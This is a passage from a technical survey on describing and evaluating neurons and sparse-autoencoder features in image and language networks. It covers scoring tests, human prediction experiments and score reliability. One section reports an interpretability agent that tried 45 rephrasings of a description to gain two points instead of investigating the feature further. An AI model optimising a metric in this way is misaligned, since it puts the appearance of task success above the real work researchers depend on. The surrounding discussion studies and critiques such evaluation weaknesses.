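| Feature found from the rule | 0.19 | 0.61 | 9,798 |

The first row measures the quality of the rule. On average, the rule accepted 73% of the original tokens, but these made up only 41% of everything it accepted. If these averages described a single set, the rule would accept nearly twice as many tokens as the set contains.

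The second row shows the result of using the rule to find the feature again. The search found a far larger feature, and only 19% of its tokens fitted the rule. In one case, a rule describing farming terms led to a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The 19% shouldn't be read as the rule's accuracy, because it is partly due to the search method, which requires a single feature to cover most of the accepted tokens even if no feature matches them closely.

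The rules had looked better in the first test because tokens from the set made up a much larger share of the unseen sample than of the vocabulary. Suppose 1,000 tokens out of 100,000 activate a feature, and a rule accepts 90% of these and 10% of the others. In a sample with equal numbers of activating and non-activating tokens, nine out of ten accepted tokens are correct. In the whole vocabulary, the rule accepts 900 correct tokens and 9,900 wrong ones.

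Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for features related to single letters. The feature that best covers words beginning with "b" is also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it responds to something more like a "b" near the start. One rule for this feature scored 0.93 on unseen tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The experiments used isolated tokens from one layer of one model, and features that depend on context may behave differently. The results still show why a description needs contrasting examples from the full range of inputs as well as a few carefully matched ones.

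### What a unit does to the output

All these descriptions concern the inputs that activate a unit. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a description should also cover the unit's effect on what the model writes. In their example, a feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The inputs and outputs together suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would show alone.

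They tested two ways of describing a feature's effect on the model's output. One calculates directly from the feature's direction which tokens it makes more or less likely. The other amplifies the feature while the model reads random passages, and records which tokens change most in probability. A language model then turns either list of tokens into a description.

To test a description of a feature's effect on the output, they had the model write text while amplifying that feature, and again while amplifying each of two other features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Output-based descriptions did better on this test, while descriptions from activating inputs were usually better at predicting what activates the feature. The differences were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining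 both kinds of information generally gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and covered complementary aspects for 23. The output description was a more general version of the input description for another 23, and the two had no clear relation for the remaining 13. The sample included only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

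SAEExplainer's descriptions did better on the output test than Neuronpedia's in five of the six layers, although its training rewarded only activation. Its describer works from the feature's direction, which also determines the feature's effect on the output. This may be an advantage over working from examples.

A feature's effects on the model's output can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features for which Neuronpedia had no activating text and built prompts from the tokens that each feature affects. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker and a single token. Such a short prompt shows that the feature can be active, but it is weak evidence of the feature's role in ordinary text.

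For a language model, an example set can include both passages that activate the unit and passages that the model writes with and without the unit amplified. The generated passages can be compared directly, because the prompt stays the same and only the unit's activation changes. However, strong amplification can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so the researcher should try several strengths and report them.

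## How well people learn from example sets

A researcher can show someone the example set without a written description and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new inputs. If the predictions are right, the person has learned something about the unit from the examples, even if nobody can put it into words. The main experiments of this kind use image networks.

### Choosing between two photographs

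Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether generated images help people predict a unit's activation. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one that strongly activates the unit. They then rated their confidence and saw the right answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

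Each unit was a channel of Inception-V1, with its activation averaged over the whole picture. In the first experiment, 10 people who knew about image networks judged 45 units from nine layers. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. With images generated by Olah and colleagues' method, they were right 82% of the time. With photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, answered about 3.7 seconds faster, and felt more confident.

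A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied the number and type of reference images. People with no knowledge of image networks did about as well as the experts. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the original comparison online with 260 participants and nine of the units (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

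| Experiment | Reference images per trial | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment | One strong | 73% | 64% |
| Second experiment | Nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Online repeat | Nine strong, nine weak | 84% | 65% |

Photographs did better than generated images in every experiment. The results for generated images also varied more between experiments, and the 82% from the first experiment now looks high. Photographs may have had an advantage because the new images were also photographs, but the test is reasonable because people usually want to know how a unit responds to real inputs.

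The generated images also produced activations about ten times higher than the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once activations reached the photographs' level, but the images then had little contrast and showed almost nothing recognisable. Keeping activations within a realistic range is therefore not enough to make this method's images useful. A program that uses a generator, like Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's, may not have this problem.

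### One example or nine

The second experiment compared four kinds of reference set, which had either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. Accuracy rose from the smallest set to the largest by 18 percentage points for photographs and by 8 for generated images. The paper shows the results for the other two kinds only in a graph. Adding strongly or weakly activating images tended to help, but some of the differences were not statistically significant, so it is hard to tell how much of the 18-point gain came from the eight extra strong images and how much from the nine weak ones.

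The design doesn't separate the number of images from their variety either. To choose the photographs, the program ranked 50,000 of them by activation, divided the top of the ranking into bands, and drew one photograph at random from each band. This gave every participant a similar range of activations but didn't control how much the photographs resembled each other. The bands were also very narrow, since all the strongly activating photographs came from the top 110. For the generated images, the program added a diversity term whenever it made more than one, so going from one image to nine usually increased the variety as well as the number. To measure the effect of variety, a researcher could show one group nine near-copies and another group nine different pictures with the same activations.

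Some of Borowski and colleagues' observations suggest that variety can make a unit harder to understand. The reference images for units that participants found difficult were often diverse. In each of the two hardest cases, four of the ten participants chose correctly with one type of reference image, and nine did with the other.

These impressions are based on ten answers per unit and condition, and they don't show that choosing varied images is a mistake. A unit whose strongest images are very different may respond to several concepts, which would make it hard to learn from any small set. Sorting the images into groups first might help, but Borowski and colleagues didn't try this.

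### Predicting the effect of a change

A participant can choose the right photograph without knowing which part of it activates the unit. Suppose a unit responds to snow, and all nine reference images show huskies in the snow. If the choice is between another husky in the snow and a plate of food, the participant will choose the husky whether they think the unit responds to dogs or to snow. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge on the study's project page that the task is really to choose the photograph that is more similar to the strongly activating images.

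Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) designed their main experiment to test causal understanding, which they define as the ability to predict the effect of an intervention. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, with a square patch covering part of each copy. The patch's sides were 40% as long as the photograph's. A program tried every position for the patch, then used the one that left the activation highest for one copy and the one that left it lowest for the other. The participant had to say which copy activates the unit more.

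In the husky example, one copy might hide the dog and the other much of the snow. Someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs would now choose the wrong copy. Overall similarity to the reference images helps much less here because both copies come from the same photograph.

The experiment covered 18 units of Inception-V1. Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different type of reference image:

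- nine generated images, made with a diversity term;
- nine photographs that strongly activate the unit;
- five photographs and four generated images;
- nine photographs, blurred except for the part that matters most to the unit;
- no reference images.

Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time. The other four groups were right 66% to 68% of the time, and the differences among those groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

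Simple strategies that ignore the reference images also do better than 60%. Someone who always assumes that the unit responds to the main object in the picture would be right about 63% of the time, as would someone who always chooses the copy where the square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. The examples therefore improved accuracy by only about three to five points over these strategies.

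In theory, generated images should show more clearly than photographs which part of a picture matters, but in this experiment they did no better. The generated images were varied, but no group saw a set of similar ones, so the effect of variety is unknown here too.

Accuracy depended heavily on the unit. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but clearly worse than chance on another. They also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. A large square can hide several things, or only part of what the unit responds to, so some trials may have been hard even for someone who understood the unit.

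### Less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reused the task with two photographs on nine networks. The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network, and about 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Participants did better with photographs than with generated images for every network on which the study compared them. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than Inception-V1, the oldest of the nine.

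The study also tested how much the results depend on using extreme photographs in the questions. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but took the question photographs from less extreme positions in the activation ranking, starting with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply even at this level, and was close to chance with generated reference images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the study tested only photographs as references. Units that were easy to understand with extreme photographs were not always easy to understand with less extreme ones.

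The high scores in the earlier experiments therefore show that people can separate a unit's strongest inputs from its weakest. They provide much less evidence about whether people can predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered whether the harder test was unfair. The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly might show one concept and the less extreme ones another, making the reference images misleading. They argue against this because the activations form a single smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top. But this doesn't rule it out, because the activations of CaffeNet's face detector could easily form a smooth distribution too, and someone who had seen only its dog faces would find it hard to predict its response to a human face.

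A wider range of activations helped Meissen and colleagues' describing model on two of three datasets. The human experiments always used reference images from the extremes, so they don't show whether a wider range would also help people.

### Answering by elimination

The weakly activating images can also help participants answer correctly even if they understand little about the unit. If these images all show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other must be the right answer. Several of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they had used this strategy.

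In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured its effect. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit, and kept the weakly activating ones. If the task measured only participants' understanding of what the unit responds to, they should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for units in ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units in a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network.

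The new baselines reverse the order of two networks in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer's is about 26 points above its own. Subtracting the baseline is only a rough correction, because someone who has understood the strongly activating images may not need to eliminate anything.

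Given the control experiment, part of the benefit of weakly activating images in 2020 probably came from making the wrong answer easy to recognise, since the wrong photograph came from the same extreme as the weak reference images. In practice, most inputs to a unit are at neither extreme, so elimination would be less useful.

### Similarity without a concept

A computer program can do the same task using nothing but the similarity between pictures. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel calculate a number for each of the two new photographs:

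d = average similarity to the strong images − average similarity to the weak images.

The program chooses the photograph with the higher d, with a confidence determined by the difference between the two values. The similarity measure comes from networks trained to match human judgements of which pictures look alike. The program uses no hypothesis about what the unit responds to.

The program's scores nevertheless predict how well people do. Across individual units, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, and noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks. In a new experiment with 236 participants, people did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones.

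This shows that people could solve the task by matching pictures, without learning the unit's concept, though it doesn't prove that they do. For example, one unit in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. A participant who has seen examples of both can match a new dog to the dogs and a new windmill to the windmills without noticing the triangles. A better test would use something unlike any of the examples, such as a sailing boat if it activates the unit, because only someone who had noticed the triangles would have a reason to choose it.

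### Pointing to the feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with a task that participants can't solve by elimination. They tested SAE features from six vision transformers. Participants saw a generated image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with maps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. For each new photograph, the researchers chose features that mattered most to the network's classification of it, so the photograph didn't have to be among those that activate the feature most.

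A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. The median score was 86 for a transformer trained to classify labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose networks of about the same size, including CLIP and DINOv2. Scores tended to be higher for networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas.

So people can often locate a feature in a new photograph after seeing a small set of examples. But someone who saw no examples and clicked on the main object might also score above 50, just as participants in the occlusion experiment did better than chance without reference images. Testing a group without examples would show how much of the score comes from the example set.

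In a separate task, other participants described what they thought each feature represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about DINOv2's features (3.68 on average), although DINOv2 scored lowest of the six networks on the clicking task and participants agreed least on what its features represented.

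## Testing a description against new inputs

A judge, usually a language model, tests a description by using it to predict how the unit responds to new inputs. A description can be too narrow or too broad, and most tests are much better at catching one of these errors than the other.

### What each test measures

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge predicts the unit's activation at every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. This is the most demanding test, because the judge has to predict both where the unit activates and how strongly. But Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers traditionally run it only on passages that activate the unit. Used this way, the test can't detect that a description also fits many passages that don't activate the unit.

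Detection is much cheaper than simulation because the judge only predicts whether a whole passage activates the unit. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with an open-weight judge costs about $600 by detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation.

Fuzzing, where the judge decides whether the marked words are the right ones, catches different errors than detection does. For the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" would do well on fuzzing, because the judge only has to notice whether "stop" is marked. It would do badly on detection if the test included passages with "stop" in other contexts.

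Purity is one of four measures that Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed for language models. The judge rates real passages by whether they clearly contain the described concept, partly contain it or don't contain it. The program drops the partial cases and ranks the rest by activation. At each passage that contains the concept, it calculates what share of the passages so far contain it, and then averages these shares. If the concept appears in the passages ranked 1, 2 and 4, purity is

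(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92.

If the described concept appears in the passages ranked 2, 4 and 6, purity is only 0.5, because the passages ranked 1, 3 and 5 are about something else. Purity is therefore a good way to find a second concept that the description leaves out.

A researcher can also generate new inputs from the description and measure whether they activate the unit. *CoSy* (2024) does this for image networks, using an image generator, and compares the results with the unit's activations on photographs of random concepts. *LINE* (2026), which uses this test for its own descriptions of neurons, explains its two scores. One is the AUC, the measure that PRISM uses for text. The other is

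(mean for generated images − mean for control images) / standard deviation for control images.

With means of 7 and 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the score is (7 − 3) / 2 = 2. A description that is too narrow can still score highly, since pictures of spaniels will activate a unit that responds to all dogs. A low score may mean that the description is wrong or that the generator produced poor images of the concept.

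| Test | Errors it catches well | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Wrong words or wrong strengths | Too broad, if every test passage activates the unit |
| Detection | Wrong kind of passage | Wrong word within the right passage |
| Fuzzing | Wrong word | Wrong context for the right word |
| Purity | A second concept missing from the description | Slightly imprecise wording |
| Generating inputs | Wrong or too broad | Too narrow |

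### A detection score in detail

Suppose that a judge uses two descriptions of the same unit to classify 40 unseen passages, of which 20 activate the unit.

| Description | Activating passages accepted | Other passages accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | (8 + 20) / 40 = 0.70 |
| Broader | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | (14 + 18) / 40 = 0.80 |

The narrow description scores 0.70 although it misses 12 of the 20 activating passages. Half of the score depends on rejecting non-activating passages, which is easy for a description that fits very few passages. Descriptions written from generated text had the same weakness.

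The broader description has a better balance, but its score doesn't measure how often it would be wrong in ordinary text. At the rates in the table, if only one passage in 1,000 activates the unit, fewer than 1% of the passages the description accepts will activate it. The narrow description may have the same problem. Even if it wrongly accepted one in ten of the passages that don't activate the unit, it would still correctly reject 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time.

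The score also doesn't show which kind of error a description makes. A third description that accepted all 20 activating passages and 8 of the others would also score 0.80. It makes sense to report the two acceptance rates separately and to test many more non-activating passages than activating ones.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks how well different scores respond to these errors. One test removes some of the labels that mark where a concept is present, which makes the concept too narrow. Another adds extra labels, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often the scores fell for units in the last layer and an earlier layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes.

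| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of activating inputs that fit the concept) | 96% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Precision (share of fitting inputs that activate the unit) | 48% / 45% | 99% / 100% |
| Accuracy | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 96% / 100% | 99% / 66% |
| Correlation with activation | 99% / 100% | 99% / 100% |

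Balanced accuracy, like the detection score above, gives equal weight to activating and other inputs. It was much better than recall or precision alone, but for the earlier layer it did not fall in about a third of the cases with extra labels. Of the five scores in the table, only correlation across the whole dataset was reliable for both errors in both layers.

### Weaker activations and near misses

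Many studies show human raters a unit's strongest inputs and ask how well a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this measures only recall. The description "things" would pass, because every input fits it. This method also doesn't test whether the description fits weaker activations. When Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions written from the strongest excerpts, accuracy fell steeply on excerpts with low activations.

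The choice of non-activating inputs matters just as much. In a 2026 forum post about SAE features, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that seemed to respond to "video". When they tried sentences about music videos, they found that it responded to recorded evidence instead. Suppose a detection test uses 20 activating passages that all mention a video and 20 random others that don't. The description "video" then gets a perfect score. If we replace ten of the random passages with ones about music videos, the judge accepts those too, and the score drops to 0.75.

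Such near misses are rarer in ordinary text than in a test built around them, so results on them should be reported separately from results on random passages. Paulo and colleagues write that how to choose non-activating examples needs further work.

### Asking people about the whole range

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen et al., CVPR 2026 version) measures how well a description fits a neuron across a whole dataset. Raters say whether an image contains the described concept, and the score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations. Labelling all 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600, so the paper presents two ways to reduce the cost.

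One way to reduce the number of images needed is to avoid choosing them purely at random. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no example. The program uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images contain the concept. It then mostly picks images that should affect the correlation most, such as those with a high activation that also seem to contain the concept. To keep the result unbiased, it gives less weight to images that it was more likely to pick. If an image was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample, its answer counts one fiftieth as much. This method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

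The other is to treat the raters' answers as uncertain evidence, since they were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose that a concept is present in 5% of images, and two of three raters say that they see it. A majority vote would count it as present. Bayes' rule gives a probability of only

(0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05) / (0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 + 0.23² × 0.77 × 0.95) = 0.15.

Using such probabilities instead of votes reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of the study, which covered 1,000 descriptions of neurons in two image networks, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, we should still expect the estimated correlations to be off by 20% to 25%, so they are better for comparing methods than for judging a single neuron.

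Descriptions from the Linear Explanations method did best, with an average correlation of 0.21. The two methods based on language models averaged only 0.10 and 0.11, although one of them, MAIA, can run its own experiments on a neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that these two methods produce descriptions that are too specific because they focus too much on the strongest inputs. Linear Explanations is designed to fit the whole range.

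The winner may have had an advantage because it uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions, and these averages also use SigLIP's estimates to interpret the raters' answers. Without those estimates, its lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, shrank and was not statistically significant on either network (0.13 against 0.10 on one, 0.10 against 0.09 on the other).

The low scores are more striking than the ranking. A correlation of 0.21 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Even a correct description would score below 1, because a yes-or-no label can't show how strongly the neuron activates and raters make mistakes. But the result leaves little doubt that one short phrase describes most of these neurons badly.

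### Why descriptions fail

Puri and colleagues use several measures together to find out what is wrong with a description. Besides purity, they measure:

- clarity, whether texts written from the description activate the unit more than random texts do;
- responsiveness, whether real passages that contain the concept activate the unit more than passages that don't;
- faithfulness, whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

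One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high because the description is close enough for identifying the right passages. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. For another feature, the description captured the main concept, but purity was low because the feature also responds to unrelated concepts. A third description was too broad, which lowered responsiveness and purity.

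A single score can miss problems with a description. Puri and colleagues examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

In a comparison of 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the SAE features had higher purity (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). As in the "belt" example, a feature may represent one concept and still be hard to describe, because the concept is so specific that inputs based on a slightly vague description fail to activate the feature. Clarity fell to 0.46 with an autoencoder four times as large.

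Clarity and responsiveness don't account for the direction of the difference, so a neuron that is always less active when the concept is present gets a perfect score. This makes sense for neurons that represent a concept by low values, but showing that a concept activates a neuron also requires checking the direction.

### How stable the scores are

If a description scores 0.80, a repeat of the procedure with other examples should give a similar result. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and varied four choices one at a time:

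- the dataset, using the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia or computer code;
- the examples drawn, with five random draws of ten passages from a pool of the 100 strongest, and a new description for each draw;
- the describing model, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient. When we score many features several times each, the scores vary partly because the features differ and partly because the same feature gets different scores. The coefficient is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features:

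reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within them is 0.01, reliability is 0.75, which counts as good. A reliability below 0.5 counts as poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when there are no stable differences between features. Each cell of the table gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

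| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Examples drawn | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable test overall, yet its reliability across draws was only 0.178 on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus. A reliability of 0.178 means that about four fifths of the variation in scores comes from differences between scores of the same feature. Fuzzing was more reliable across draws, but its scores changed substantially when only the wording changed.

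In a separate analysis, the draw of examples explained 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and 67% and 62% of the variance in purity on the two models. The type of autoencoder never explained more than 11%. A difference between two autoencoders measured on one draw may therefore be due mostly to chance.

Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four datasets. But the ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random selections would. The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot, so comparing descriptions doesn't reveal this instability.

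Some of the differences between datasets may be real. A feature for programming code has few good examples in Wikipedia, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same BERT neuron can show different patterns in different datasets. This is a weaker explanation for the Pile and C4, because both are broad text collections, yet the overlap between their top ten features by simulation score was still below chance. Changing the dataset also changes the examples drawn, so some of the dataset effect probably comes from the draw.

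The draw results probably overstate how unreliable a careful test would be. Detection used only about ten activating and ten other passages per feature. With 20 passages, the measured accuracy of a description whose true accuracy is 0.80 will typically be off by about 0.09 by chance. Many features also had fewer than ten activating passages in the sample, so their pools must have either held far fewer than 100 passages or been filled up with passages in which they were hardly active. More test passages and a larger text collection might raise the coefficients considerably.

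This may also help explain why fuzzing looked better in an earlier study. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 descriptions and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. Fuzzing correlated most strongly with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Their tests typically used 100 or more passages per feature.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure with several draws before interpreting any difference in scores. The results need caution if reliability is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would produce. Besides the details of the dataset and sampling, they want researchers to report the describing model's version and at least one measure of stability. A stable score can still be wrong, because Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they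 measure how well people can interpret a feature.

### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

If descriptions fail because the describer never tests them, a describer that runs experiments should do better. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and found problems with 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven left out the feature's effect on the output, which would have described it better, three were hard to read, and two were wrong.

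They then built an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps. It could look at examples from different activation levels, write sentences to test a hypothesis, amplify the feature, and score its own draft descriptions. They compared its descriptions of 27 features with those from Delphi and from human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and amplify features.

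| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature and roughly matched Delphi but didn't beat it. The experts scored lowest. The post's summary overstates their deficit by comparing their detection score of 58% with the averages of the other two, but the gap is still 14 to 16 points after correcting for this.

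Some of the experts' low scores are clearly due to flaws in the test. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description, which scored 59%, was that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Any passage that fits Delphi's description also fits the expert's, so a judge that applied both correctly would have accepted at least as many activating passages with the expert's. For another feature, the expert described its effect on the next word, which may be right but is hard to use for sorting passages.

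The judge may also have favoured the automatic descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote them and did the judging, so it may have found its own style easier to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne noticed that the agent drifted towards Delphi's style because this scored better. In one case it tried 45 rephrasings of a description to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further.

This doesn't establish that the experts' descriptions were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne say they were, but they used criteria that they had set themselves and told the experts to follow. One expert description scored well below chance, and even a careful investigation can reach a wrong answer. Paulo and colleagues found that the human descriptions in their study scored about as well as those written by language models, so the long, qualified style in this experiment seems a likelier cause of the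 low scores than a lack of skill. To test this, other people could use the same descriptions to classify the same passages. If they classified passages much more accurately than the judge did when using the experts' descriptions, the problem would lie with the judge.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features may limit the scores, because many have no clean one-sentence description. The best scores averaged 92% for features active mainly on one word and 77% for features whose activity is spread over many words, but each group had only five features. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise the general problem that such scores depend on both the quality of the description and how interpretable the feature is. A low score can come from a bad description of a clear feature or a good attempt at describing an unclear one.

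### A checklist

Someone who reads that a unit represents a given concept can ask:

1. Which activation range and which datasets did the examples come from, and does the description also fit weaker activations and other datasets?
2. What share of unseen activating inputs fits the description, and what share of the other inputs does?
3. Did the other inputs include near misses as well as random ones?
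4. Do new inputs made from the description activate the unit more than inputs made from closely related concepts?
5. Did the researchers keep the final test inputs separate from those they used to write the description or choose between drafts?
6. Does the result hold when they repeat the procedure with different examples?
7. If the claim is about what the unit does in the network, did they change its activation and measure the effect on the output?
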